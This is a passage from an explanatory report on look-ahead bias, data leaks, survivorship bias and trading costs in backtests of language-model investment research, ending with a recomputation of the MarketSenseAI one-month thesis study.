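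Wang also had Luna forecast the next 20 days from the same data with and without company names. The forecasts' AUC measures how well they separate two possible outcomes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Adding the names lowered it by 0.047, so they did not help. Wang concludes that the model did not use its memory in this task but might do so in others.

### Finding where the model's knowledge ends

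Tests like these depend on knowing the training cutoff, and the vendor's published date may not be right for financial facts. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cutoff with 9,000 multiple-choice questions about facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. There are 200 questions for each month, covering economic policy, industries, market movements and individual assets in China and the United States. The model answers without documents or web access. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

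The researchers plot accuracy by month and first test whether it declines at all. If it does, they fit a line that stays flat at a high level, declines steadily, then stays flat at a low level. They take the first month at the low level as the boundary. For Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy fell from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February, and the boundary was February, which matches Anthropic's published cutoff date. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-5.6-Sol, but the boundary was June 2026. Estimates from resampled questions mostly fell between March and June.

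One reason for such gaps is that "cutoff" has no standard meaning. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the end of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. Another reason is that a model's knowledge can decrease gradually across the last several months it covers, and the boundary marks the end of that decline. Developers may also add newer text in later stages of training. A model may still know individual facts from after the boundary.

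Li and colleagues tested whether models rank assets better in months they may remember. At the start of each month, four models sorted 30 US assets (15 stocks and 15 exchange-traded funds) into high, medium and low expected returns. The prompts included names, tickers and summaries of past prices. To adjust for how hard each month was, the researchers subtracted the IC of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, from each model's IC for the same month. On average, this relative IC was 0.331 lower after the boundary than before the decline in knowledge began (p = 0.0049). In a similar test with 30 Chinese assets, it fell by only 0.051 (p = 0.25).

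Memory doesn't explain the levels in the US result well, even though the fall after the boundary looks like strong evidence for it. If memory had been the main advantage, the newer models should have clearly beaten the older one before the boundary and roughly matched it afterwards, when none of them could remember the outcomes. Instead, they were only about 0.05 ahead before and about 0.28 behind afterwards. Three of the four models had only three months of data after the boundary, so a few assets that did unexpectedly well or badly could have produced much of the fall.

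The same study found a clearer loss of recall for company earnings. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct earnings per share, within a small margin, for 87% of company quarters reported before its knowledge declined and 31% of those reported after the boundary. But when the models forecast earnings from older documents, their errors showed no matching change relative to the older model. Like Wang's result, this suggests that a model can recall an outcome when asked and still make little use of it in a forecast.

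### Testing only after the cutoff

The most direct remedy is to test only on dates that the training data cannot cover. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, argue that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. But testing only on later dates usually leaves too little data for current models. With an ICIR of 0.5, a monthly test needs about 32 months for 80% power. By early December 2026, a model whose knowledge ends in June has only five full months of such data. Llama-3.3-70B, with its December 2023 cutoff, has 35, but few developers would now choose such an old model to write theses.

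Comparing results before and after the cutoff doesn't measure the bias reliably either. Sarkar and Vafa note that returns may be easier to predict in one period than in the other. Performance could therefore fall after the cutoff even if memory had no effect, or stay level because returns became easier to predict and this offset the lost memory. They recommend at least reporting the two periods separately.

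### Hiding names and dates

Developers can keep the earlier years by removing the details that trigger recall, but it is hard to remove them all. After Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from earnings-call excerpts, a language model still identified the company in 70% of them. When they removed dates, the year that the model guessed had a correlation of 0.79 with the true year. One of Glasserman and Lin's masked headlines still mentioned the video game "Halo Infinite", which points to Microsoft. Sarkar and Vafa also tried telling the model not to use later information, but that did not stop the leaks.

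Wang masked more thoroughly for the trading tests, replacing tickers with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescaling prices to start at 100. Wang then compared 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the model was given the real names and dates. The named runs earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mainly because they held more of the market. Their market loading was 0.21 higher on average, and it was higher in 38 of the 43 pairs. The extra exposure doesn't look like memory, because those 38 pairs must include many from 2022, when the market fell and a model that remembered the fall should have held less.

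Masking can also remove information that an analyst would legitimately use. Roy and colleagues cite a study of earnings calls in which this loss was often worse than the bias that masking was meant to prevent. The problem is probably greater for a full investment thesis, which depends on the company's products, competitors and management. A masked backtest also tests a different system from the one that customers use.

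### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can avoid the problem by training a separate model for each date. For *DATEDGPT* (2026), Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, on web pages collected up to that year. They also used pages from the same period to build the question-and-answer examples that teach each model to follow instructions.

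This allows a direct comparison on 61,290 cases of company news from 2014 to 2024. In the clean test, a model whose training data ended in one year rated the next year's headlines. In the biased test, the 2024 model rated all the headlines. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratings went with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher in the clean test and 33.0 basis points higher in the biased test. Portfolios built on the ratings had Sharpe ratios of 3.20 and 3.65, respectively. The biased test overstated the difference in returns by about 17% and the Sharpe ratio by about 14%.

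The abstract reports a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. This is the return associated with a one-standard-deviation change in the difference between the biased and clean ratings, in a regression that also includes the clean rating. It shows that the 2024 model's changed answers were informative, but it doesn't measure the gain from using the biased ratings instead of the clean ones, which was 4.7 basis points (33.0 − 28.3).

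Some of that gain may come from understanding the headlines better rather than from memory, since the 2024 model also did slightly better than the earliest one on general language tests. Yan and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, partly because they trained every model on the same amount of text. They found no significant premium for ChronoGPT, another family of date-limited models, but its ratings predicted returns poorly overall.

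The main limitation is ability. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the 2024 model scored 23.7%, no better than guessing. It can classify a headline but could not write a useful thesis from five quarters of accounts. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap to ordinary models by training models of up to 4 billion parameters, with a version for each month from 2013 to 2024. These are still tiny compared with the commercial models used for investment research.

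### Correcting or filtering the answers

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model unchanged and adjust its choice of words. They tune one small model on material to forget, such as text from after 2010, and another on material to keep. For each possible next word:

adjusted score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

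The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose α is 1 and the large model gives "rose" a score of 6 and "fell" a score of 5. The forget model gives them 4 and 1, and the keep model gives both 2. The adjusted scores are 6 + (2 − 4) = 4 for "rose" and 5 + (2 − 1) = 6 for "fell", so "fell" now scores higher.

The method reduced recall of company mergers with almost no loss on a general test. It also changed which airline shares a model picked by weakening the influence of the airlines' past performance. Merchant and Levy did not test it in a return backtest. The method needs access to the large model's word scores, and it can become unstable when the small models format their answers differently from the large one.

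Roy and colleagues instead tried to discard contaminated forecasts using membership inference, which estimates whether a text was in a model's training data from how well the model predicts its words. They applied five such methods to seven small models and 42,800 prompts about 50 large US companies. For a given date, the raw scores seemed to separate models that had trained on that period from models that had not, with an AUC of up to 0.99. But some models produce higher scores than others on any text. After the researchers adjusted for this, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, about the level of guessing.

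The first version of their paper, from March 2026, reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for the filtered portfolio, but the second version withdraws that result. The researchers had charged trading costs only to the competing strategies, and had annualised returns from dates about three weeks apart as if they were consecutive trading days. After they corrected these errors, none of the filters improved risk-adjusted returns, and leaving out the weakest model worked better than any of them. The test covered 277 days, and they estimate that detecting an effect of the size they observed would take about 862, so a small benefit remains possible.

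### Why the size of the bias varies

The measured effect of memory ranges from almost nothing to a large part of the result. Roy and colleagues cite a study by the developers of ChronoGPT that found modest look-ahead bias in forecasts based on news. They also cite a benchmark in which a DeepSeek model's returns fell by about 22 percentage points after its training cutoff, although the market may have changed at the same time.

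Recall varies partly because some price moves get more coverage than others. Journalists wrote about Kodak's jump for months, while few people write about a 0.4% move in a medium-sized insurer. Recall also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna recalled 2022 well, but Llama 3.2 3B did not. The 17% inflation in *DATEDGPT* comes from a model smaller than Llama 3.2 3B and probably smaller than Luna, so it may understate the bias in a leading commercial model.

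What the prompt asks for also affects whether the model uses what it has memorised. Asking for the direction of a named stock on a given date encourages recall, whereas asking for an earnings forecast from supplied accounts gives the model other material to use. Memory adds little when the document already points clearly to the right answer.

A backtest of monthly theses on large US companies makes recall more likely because it uses a powerful model, heavily covered companies, and documents full of names and dates. The longer horizon may add to the problem, since articles and annual reviews retell a stock's rise over a month or a year far more often than its move on an ordinary day. But the long prompts also give the model plenty of other evidence, so it may rely less on memory. Developers therefore cannot correct such a backtest by subtracting the inflation that someone else measured with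 headlines.

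## What else can leak the future or flatter a backtest?

A backtest can leak the future even if the model has memorized no later events, because the developers' data and code may give it information that was not yet available on the simulated date. The simulation can also assume prices, stock lists or costs that no real investor would have had.

### News that comes out after the price

Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date. Suppose a stock closes at $100 at 16:00 New York time, and at 16:05 a headline reports that the company's profit beat forecasts. Both have the same date, so the backtest pairs the headline with that day's close and buys at $100. But the stock opens at $104 in the next regular trading session, the following morning. If it then closes at $103.90, the backtest records a gain of 3.9%, while someone who bought at the open lost 0.1%.

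Wang measured this effect with a simple rule for large US stocks in 2026: buy a stock for one day after a headline reports better results than analysts expected or a higher company forecast, and short it for one day after the reverse. Wang also compared the two timings for scores that rate the tone of headlines:

| | Joined by calendar date, traded from that day's close | Replayed by publication time, traded from the next open |
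|---|---|---|
| Earnings-headline rule, return per trade | +32.0 basis points | −6.7 basis points |
| Same rule, after-close headlines only | +103.0 basis points | −8.3 basis points |
| Word-list tone score, IC with next day's return | 0.032 (t = 3.4) | 0.005 (t = 0.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna's tone score, IC with next day's return | 0.050 (t = 5.6) | 0.021 (t = 2.5) |

All of the rule's profit came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close. If each of those headlines led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the calendar-date version lost about 16 basis points on average. Luna's tone score still had a positive IC with the correct timing, so it contained some information, but the wrong timing more than doubled the IC.

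Earnings news causes most of these errors because companies often release results in the evening. In Wang's data, 39% of headlines with new earnings facts came out after the market closed, compared with 1% of those about analyst ratings. The errors matter less for a system that writes theses once a month, because they affect only companies with news on the evening of the thesis date.

Timing shortcuts vary widely in how much they distort a backtest. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one backtest rule at a time for models that forecast returns from past prices and trading volumes. A simple regression model that forecast large US stocks five days ahead had a Sharpe ratio of 0.68 in the correct version. When the researchers let it use a day's high, low, close and volume to buy at that same day's open, the ratio rose by 21.65. Averages that extended three days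 into the future raised it by 19.43. Buying at the close that the model had just used, instead of at the next open, lowered it by only 0.03.

Buying at that close is slightly unrealistic, but the model's data contained nothing from after it. The 16:05 headline, however, comes after the price at which the backtest buys, so its returns include the market's reaction to the headline. A Sharpe ratio above 20 is obviously an error, but a smaller leak that raised the ratio from 0.7 to 1.5 could easily be mistaken for skill.

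### Replaying the test with a random future

Developers can check automatically for many such leaks. Wang's replay check takes a finished run, picks a cut day, and replaces every later price and headline with a random one. It then replays the model's recorded answers and rebuilds the prompts. If any prompt up to the cut day differs from the original, it must have contained something from after the cut. The check takes little compute because it doesn't call the model again.

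The check can miss a leak if the cut falls on the wrong day. Suppose an agent decides on Friday and the code wrongly includes Friday evening's headlines. If the cut is on Friday, the check randomises those headlines, the prompt changes, and the developer finds the leak. If the cut is on the following Tuesday, the headlines stay the same and the run passes. A Thursday cut also misses the leak, because the check then doesn't compare Friday's prompt.

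Wang planted four leaks in each of 12 recorded runs, 48 in total. Three of the four reached at most one day ahead: calendar-date matching, the next day's return, and headlines timestamped four hours early. The fourth dated some headlines three days early. The agents made decisions every fifth trading day, but the check for leaks used three cut days at fixed points in the test period. In 2026 none of these cut days fell on a decision day, and the check missed all 12 one-day leaks in that year's runs. When Wang moved the cuts to the nearest decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks.

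The problem is worse for monthly theses. If a thesis is written every 21 trading days, three cut days chosen without regard to the schedule have about a 14% chance of including a thesis date.

The check covers only the dates and data that the developer tried, so code that passes may still have leaks. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) proves that no general procedure can certify every leak-free program, although a search can find leaks where they exist. It also gives a fast method that guarantees the absence of leaks in programs written in a restricted language.

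The replay check also relies on the dates in the data being correct. If a news supplier dates a story too early, or a database replaces an old figure with a corrected one, the same error appears in both versions of the prompt, so the run passes.

### Accounts, statistics and web pages that change later

Company accounts can enter a backtest several weeks too early. Companies usually publish results for a quarter ending on 31 March in late April or May. If a database files the results under 31 March, a backtest can use them for a thesis dated early April.

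Leaks from restated accounts are harder to notice. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million for 2022, then finds in 2024 that it had counted some sales too early and corrects the figure to $70 million. If the database keeps only the corrected number, a backtested thesis from 2023 will use the $70 million figure before investors knew about it. The model may then rate the stock "sell" and seem to have predicted the fall that followed the correction. A fundamentals agent that reads several quarters of figures, like MarketSenseAI's, could have this problem if its backtest took the figures from a present-day database.

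Governments revise economic data too. The United States publishes its first estimate of quarterly economic output about a month after the quarter ends, revises it in each of the next two months, and often changes it again years later. Developers can avoid both problems by using the numbers as originally published, which are available in companies' original filings and in archives such as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's ALFRED.

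Web search is especially risky because filtering results by date doesn't restore pages to their earlier versions. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the filters on nearly 400 forecasting questions whose answers are now known. They searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before each question opened and fetched around 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A language model judged the pages, and its ratings exactly matched human annotators' ratings in 76% of a sample.

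The later information appeared in several ways. The owners of a missile database from 2017 had kept adding launches until 2023. An article from 2016 had a "related articles" box with a story from December 2023. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal an answer. A timeline of US-Iran conflict that runs to 2025 and lists no war suggests that there was none by 2024.

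*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that today's search engine ranks the old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before the pandemic highlights the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only later. Removing pages that mention later events would not correct this bias.

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 yes-or-no questions for which Google had returned the answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without any documents, 0.242 with leak-free ones, and 0.108 with those that leaked the most. These were the worst-affected questions, so the average effect would be smaller. They recommend using copies of web pages saved at the time.

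### Stock lists chosen with hindsight

Survivorship bias arises when a test leaves out companies that later failed or shrank. Wang's list of today's large companies is an example. Held in equal amounts, these stocks returned 40.1% in 2020, while an S&P 500 fund returned 17.2%. They lost 12.4% in 2022, when the fund lost 18.6%, and gained 11.4% in 2026, when the fund gained 12.1%. The list's advantage over the fund shrank across these years, as one would expect if hindsight helps more in earlier years, although equal weighting also affects the comparison.

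Using the same list as the benchmark removes much of the bias, but not all. Suppose a system picks stocks that have fallen by half, and of 100 such companies, ten go bankrupt and 90 gain 15%. Their true average return is 3.5%. If the list includes only companies that still exist, the average is 15%, and the system may seem to be good at picking stocks that will recover.

The remedy is to use the list as it stood on each date, including companies that later left the stock market. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with FINSABER, a backtesting framework that covers 2004 to 2024 and uses historical S&P 500 membership. The paper tests FinMem and FinAgent, which use language models to decide each day whether to buy, hold or sell a given stock. The original tests of these systems covered six months and five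 or six stocks.

The FinMem paper reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li, Kim and colleagues reran FinMem over those months with two OpenAI models, it gained 19.9% and 5.3%. Both results were still much better than holding Tesla, which lost 20.5%, but on Microsoft both reruns did worse than holding the shares.

They then extended the test to as much as 20 years for Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft. Tesla was the only stock on which both systems had higher average annual returns than buying and holding. In the wider test, they chose new stocks every year from the historical index lists. With five stocks picked at random each year (91 different stocks in total), buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, against 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. FinAgent earned more than buying and holding when the stocks were recent winners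 (14.0% a year against 9.9%), but with a much lower Sharpe ratio. In the two settings for which the researchers report alpha, neither system's alpha was significant. Any memory of the test years should have helped the language models, so these results are stronger evidence against the two systems.

One comparison cited as evidence that short tests are unstable is weaker than it looks. It sets FinMem's reported gain of 23.3% on Microsoft against a loss of 22.0% from a separate paper's run of FinMem, over a period two months longer. Microsoft's shares rose in the added months, so differences between the runs probably explain most of the reversal.

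FINSABER shows how much the choice of stocks and dates can inflate a trading system's backtest results. It doesn't settle whether monthly theses can rank stocks, because FinMem and FinAgent traded one stock at a time. Li, Kim and colleagues couldn't test MarketSenseAI because its code wasn't public.

### Costs and turnover

Roy and colleagues cite a review that checked 164 papers on language models in finance for five kinds of bias, including survivorship and neglected costs. No single kind came up in more than 28% of the papers.

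For a portfolio that only buys, a rough calculation is:

net return = gross return − 2 × turnover × cost per side

Turnover is the share of the portfolio that the investor replaces. The factor of 2 is needed because each replacement has two sides, a sale and a purchase.

The cost per side includes more than the broker's fee. If buyers currently offer $99.95 for a share and sellers ask $100.05, someone who buys immediately pays 5 basis points more than the midpoint. Large orders also push the price against the investor. Wang's simulation charges 5 basis points per side, plus a tenth of the overnight price gap, plus this market-impact term:

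impact = daily volatility × √(order size / average daily trading volume)

Suppose a stock has a daily volatility of 2% and a daily trading volume of $1 billion. A $10,000 order would move the price by about 0.6 basis points, but a $10 million order would move it by 20. A strategy that works for a small investor can therefore fail for a fund.

Small investors may instead lose part of their returns to brokers' minimum fees. FINSABER assumes a fee of at least $0.99 per order, which is about 10 basis points on a $1,000 trade. FinMem traded so often that its commission ratio was five to nine times FinAgent's.

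Luna's tone score shows how high turnover can cancel the profit from a real signal. Its IC of 0.021 was statistically significant with the correct timing, but 82% of its top group changed every day. A trading cost of 2.7 basis points per side was enough to erase the return difference between the top and bottom groups.

At 5 basis points per side, replacing 82% of a portfolio costs 2 × 0.82 × 5 = 8.2 basis points. Doing this on each of 21 trading days costs about 172 basis points a month. In the earlier example of a monthly system with an IC of 0.03, the top tenth of stocks beat the universe by 0.42% a month before costs. Replacing 82% of the portfolio once a month would leave about 0.34%. Low turnover is therefore a major advantage of monthly theses, if the signal lasts for the month.

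### Limits on selling short

Many backtests assume that an investor can short any stock at no extra cost. But a broker has to find shares to borrow, and the lender charges a fee and can usually demand the shares back. The fee is small for most large US companies, but it can be very high for a small company that many investors want to short. A fee of 30% a year is 2.5% a month, which is more than the profit from shorting a stock that falls 2% that month. Regulators can also ban short sales, as the United States temporarily did for hundreds of financial stocks in September 2008.

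Limits on short selling matter most for strategies like Lopez-Lira and Tang's. About three quarters of that strategy's return from the open onward came from shorting stocks with bad news, and it worked best in small companies. A backtest of such a strategy should exclude short positions in stocks that could not be borrowed on the trade date and charge the actual borrowing fee on the rest.

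## What did the direct test of one-month theses find?

The April 2026 study of MarketSenseAI by Fatouros and Metaxas is the most direct test so far of whether AI-written theses predict how stocks will rank over the next month. Over 19 months, the stocks the system labelled "strong buy" beat the average of the large US companies it covers by about one percentage point a month. That is a big lead, but it varied so much from month to month that luck alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about one time in five.

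Both researchers work for Alpha Tensor Technologies, which sells the system. Fatouros also manages a portfolio on eToro, a trading site where users can copy each other's trades. In May 2026, Fatouros's profile page showed about 2,300 people copying the portfolio. In a post to followers, Fatouros wrote that the same system picks the portfolio's stocks and called the study "very strong evidence this is signal, not luck". The researchers have a commercial interest in the findings, but they published enough monthly figures for anyone to recompute the main result.

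### Two earlier tests by the same company

In *Can Large Language Models Beat Wall Street?*, Fatouros, Metaxas and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label the stocks in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, for 15 months. It gave 338 buys, 1,150 holds and 12 sells. A portfolio split equally among the buys gained 35.8% before costs, while one split equally among all the stocks gained 25.2%. The researchers also compared the system with 10,000 sets of random labels, which did not have to contain the same number of buys as GPT-4's. The 12 sells did better than every random set.

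A year later, Fatouros and colleagues reported results for a version built on GPT-4o. In the S&P 100, its buys gained 55.7% over 2023 and 2024, against 42.3% for the equal-weighted index. In the S&P 500, they gained 25.8% in 2024, against 12.8%. The S&P 100 portfolio had a momentum loading of 0.18 in a factor regression, so it leaned toward stocks that had recently outperformed.

Parts of both tests must have been backtests, because both start in January 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4o's training data run to about October 2023, so it may have been trained on some of the outcomes it was supposed to predict.

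### Design and main results

Fatouros and Metaxas state that the system wrote every thesis for the 2026 study live, on the first Friday of each month. They bought equal amounts of all the strong buys, held them for a month, and compared their returns with those of the equal-weighted universe and of 10,000 random baskets of the same size.

| | S&P 500 stocks | S&P 100 stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 467 | 94 |
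| Months | 19 (from September 2024) | 35 (from May 2023) |
| Average number of strong buys | 35.1 | 9.9 |
| Strong buys, mean monthly return | 2.18% | 2.02% |
| Universe, mean monthly return | 1.15% | 1.47% |
| Strong buys, total return | 46.8% | 93.2% |
| Universe, total return | 21.6% | 62.7% |
| Months in which strong buys won | 11 | 20 |
| Random-portfolio p-value | 0.003 | 0.17 |

The returns are before trading costs, but these are too small to be a serious objection. Even replacing every strong buy each month, at 10 basis points per side, would cost 0.2 percentage points a month.

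The stock list is a slightly bigger problem. The S&P 500 data have 8,873 rows, exactly 467 companies times 19 dates, so every company has a thesis on every date. Companies that left the index during the test, for example because a competitor bought them, are therefore probably missing. A fixed list like this introduces some survivorship bias, although Fatouros and Metaxas present it as a protection against that bias. The effect on the comparison is probably small, since the strong buys and the benchmark come from the same list.

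Fatouros and Metaxas attribute the weaker S&P 100 result to the small baskets, because the average return of ten stocks varies a lot. This is reasonable, but the lead was also only about half as large (0.55 points a month). The S&P 100 result is only partly independent evidence, because all S&P 100 companies belong to the S&P 500 and 19 of the 35 months are the same.

### Recomputing the main result

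The paper's appendix lists the S&P 500 results for each month, including the strong buys' percentile among that month's random baskets.

| Month | Strong buys | Their return | Universe | Difference | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2024 | 48 | +5.93% | +6.07% | −0.14 | 48 |
| Oct 2024 | 57 | +0.16% | −1.09% | +1.25 | 91 |
| Nov 2024 | 55 | +8.40% | +6.11% | +2.28 | 91 |
| Dec 2024 | 74 | −3.99% | −4.64% | +0.65 | 88 |
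| Jan 2025 | 41 | +6.23% | +2.55% | +3.68 | >99 |
| Feb 2025 | 55 | −5.85% | −2.16% | −3.69 | <1 |
| Mar 2025 | 30 | −8.30% | −11.00% | +2.70 | 97 |
| Apr 2025 | 18 | +7.30% | +10.55% | −3.25 | 9 |
| May 2025 | 25 | +2.99% | +4.55% | −1.55 | 18 |
| Jun 2025 | 19 | +1.98% | +4.29% | −2.31 | 7 |
| Jul 2025 | 21 | +1.87% | −1.66% | +3.53 | 98 |
| Aug 2025 | 28 | +1.13% | +3.89% | −2.76 | 4 |
| Sep 2025 | 34 | +5.53% | +2.07% | +3.45 | 98 |
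| Oct 2025 | 26 | +2.71% | −1.68% | +4.40 | >99 |
| Nov 2025 | 32 | +0.81% | +2.55% | −1.75 | 6 |
| Dec 2025 | 25 | +2.99% | +0.92% | +2.07 | 97 |
| Jan 2026 | 20 | +14.11% | +4.89% | +9.22 | >99 |
| Feb 2026 | 36 | −4.70% | −1.87% | −2.83 | 3 |
| Mar 2026 | 22 | +2.07% | −2.45% | +4.51 | >99 |

The 19 differences add up to 19.46 points, so their mean is 1.02. Their standard deviation is 3.43, which gives a standard error of 3.43 / √19 = 0.79. The t-statistic is therefore 1.02 / 0.79 = 1.30, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.21. The 95% interval for the true lead runs from −0.6 to 2.7 points a month, so the data are compatible with both a very good system and a slightly harmful one.

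January 2026 contributed 9.22 of the 19.46 points. Without it, the mean falls to 0.57 and t to 0.84, and the gap in total return shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 13. This shows how much of the result depends on 20 stocks in a single month, though it isn't a fair test of the system, because any record looks worse without its best month. Fatouros and Metaxas don't list the 20 stocks, so readers can't tell whether one or two of them produced most of the gain.

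If the true lead is 1.02 points and the monthly swings stay this large, a test would need about 88 months to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The random-portfolio test gave a p-value of 0.003 for the same 19 months because it assumes much smaller swings. If the strong buys behaved like random baskets, about two of the 19 months should fall outside the 5th to 95th percentiles. Eleven do, and the chance of that is about one in three million. About 11 months should fall between the 20th and 80th percentiles, but only September 2024 does. Skill could explain the eight months above the 95th percentile, but it should also make months below the 5th rarer, and there were three.

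The random baskets' p-value of 0.003 corresponds to a lead of about 2.75 standard errors, which implies a standard error of about 0.37 points. The standard error calculated from the actual monthly differences is 0.79 points, more than twice as large. An average correlation of only about 0.1 between the picks' returns relative to the universe would be enough to cause this gap, and the early tilt toward financial companies probably contributed.

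The study therefore shows that the system was not picking at random, but not that it can tell in advance which kinds of stock will do well. Fatouros and Metaxas recommend the strong-buy list as a filter for any other portfolio method because, they say, stocks on the list have better expected returns "by construction", but that is true only if the lead reflects lasting skill.

### Do the labels rank the stocks?

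The score's mean date-level IC was 0.051 on the S&P 500 stocks (t = 2.13) and 0.018 on the S&P 100 stocks (t = 0.48). Fatouros and Metaxas describe the S&P 500 result as statistically significant confirmation that the label contains information about returns.

However, these ICs only compare strong buys with buys, which together make up 16% of the S&P 500 observations.

The reported p-value for the S&P 500 result, 0.024, is also one-sided. The two-sided value is about 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test is defensible for the score, because a strong buy is supposed to return more than a buy. But the same table also gives one-sided p-values for the agents' negative ICs, so the direction of each test seems to have been chosen to match the result. The table contains ten date-level ICs, five for each group of stocks. If the ten were independent and none of the signals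 had predictive power, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one two-sided p-value below 0.05.

The average returns for all five labels are a bigger problem for the claim that the system ranks stocks:

| Label | S&P 500 observations | Average return over the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | 666 | +1.47% |
| Buy | 749 | +1.35% |
| Hold | 6,992 | about +1.0% |
| Sell | 286 | +1.65% |
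| Strong sell | 180 | +2.98% |

Stocks rated strong sell earned twice as much as those rated strong buy, and stocks rated sell also beat the strong buys. Returns rose as expected from hold to buy to strong buy, but strong buys beat buys by only 0.12 points.

The strong buys average 1.47% here and 2.18% in the main result because these averages, like a pooled IC, mix differences between stocks with differences between months. The system issued 74 strong buys in December 2024, which lost 3.99%, and only 20 in January 2026, which gained 14.11%. Subtracting each month's universe return first gives an average lead of 0.80 points per strong buy, compared with 0.32 points from subtracting the universe's 1.15% from 1.47%.

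A similar adjustment could make the sells look better or worse. If the system issued most of its strong sells in April 2025, just before the universe gained 10.55%, much of their high return would come from that overall gain. Fatouros and Metaxas don't give monthly figures for the sells, so readers can't check this.

They offer two replies to the finding that the stocks the system rated lowest rose the most in this period. The first is that weak companies often attract many short sellers, who push the price up if they all have to buy the shares back at once. This could have happened, but the study has no short-selling data to test it. The second is that judging sell signals requires data on borrowing costs, the number of shares sold short and how easily the stocks trade, so the result reflects missing data rather than a flaw in the model. An investor would need those data to know whether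 shorting the stocks was practical, but testing whether the system ranked the stocks correctly requires only the labels and the returns.

The 12 sells in the 2024 paper looked excellent, but the 466 sells and strong sells in the 2026 study look bad. Twelve observations are too few to judge by, and even 466 may not be enough, because they come from only 19 dates.

### Market exposure and falling months

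Fatouros and Metaxas tested whether the strong buys outperformed only because they reacted more strongly to a rising market. They regressed the monthly returns of the strong buys on those of the universe and found a beta (market loading) of 0.865 and an alpha of 1.18% a month. The alpha had a t-statistic of 1.45 and a two-sided p-value of 0.17, and they describe the test as underpowered.

Beta is a good way to address this particular objection, although the estimate is rough. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.2, and the betas of the individual strong buys averaged 1.06. Even a beta of 1.2 would have added only about 0.23 points a month (0.2 × 1.15), far less than the lead of 1.02.

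They also point out that the strong buys beat the universe by more in the eight months when it fell (1.31 points on average) than in the 11 months when it rose (0.82 points). They argue that a bet on high-beta stocks or momentum would have done the opposite. But the difference between the two figures is only about a third of its standard error. The lead in rising months also came entirely from January 2026, since the strong buys trailed the universe by 0.03 points on average in the other ten.

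Individual strong buys did have fewer severe losses, with 7.5% losing more than 10% in a month, compared with 10.2% of holds. This somewhat supports the idea that the system avoids fragile companies, although the comparison again pools all the months.

According to the abstract, systems like this can find alpha "beyond what classical factor models capture". The study doesn't test that claim, because its only regression uses a single factor, the return of the stock universe. The most obvious omission is momentum, because the 2025 version of the system leaned toward recent winners. A regression on all six standard factors would be very imprecise with 19 monthly returns, but the company could run one on the portfolio's daily returns.

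### Were all the theses live?

The study's greatest strength is that the model wrote its theses live. So if the account of the S&P 500 test is accurate, neither the model's memory nor later revisions to the data can have inflated the main result.

The dates in the S&P 100 test are hard to reconcile with that account. Fatouros and Metaxas write that all the S&P 500 dates and "the large majority" of the S&P 100 dates fall after the models' training cutoff. If every thesis were live, all the dates would fall after the cutoff, because a model's training data must predate its use. The paper doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell which dates are the exceptions.

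The labels also make it unclear when the theses were written. Alpha Tensor Technologies' *MarketSenseAI S&P 100 Historical Stock Analyses* (2024), a public file of the system's recommendations from January 2023 to February 2024, uses three labels (buy, hold and sell). The 2026 study covers ten of the same months but uses five. The 2025 paper also used three labels for S&P 500 stocks throughout 2024, which includes the first four months of the main test. The company may have run two versions side by side, or it may have produced the five-label theses later. If it produced them later with a newer model, that model's memory of the period could have affected them.

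This matters little for the main result. The strong buys led by an average of 1.01 points in the four overlapping months and 1.03 points in the other 15. The company could remove the remaining doubt about future results by publishing each month's labels before the returns are known. The public file, however, appeared in July 2024, after the outcomes.

The study also does not report the exact price at which each one-month return starts, so some theses may have used news that came out after that price. The effect is probably small over a whole month.

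### Which agent does the thesis come from?

Fatouros and Metaxas also tried to work out how much each of the four specialist agents contributed to a thesis. They converted the thesis and the four analyses into embeddings of 1,536 numbers each. Then they looked for the mix of the four analyses that comes closest to the thesis, using non-negative least squares:

minimise ‖t − (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄)‖², with every w ≥ 0

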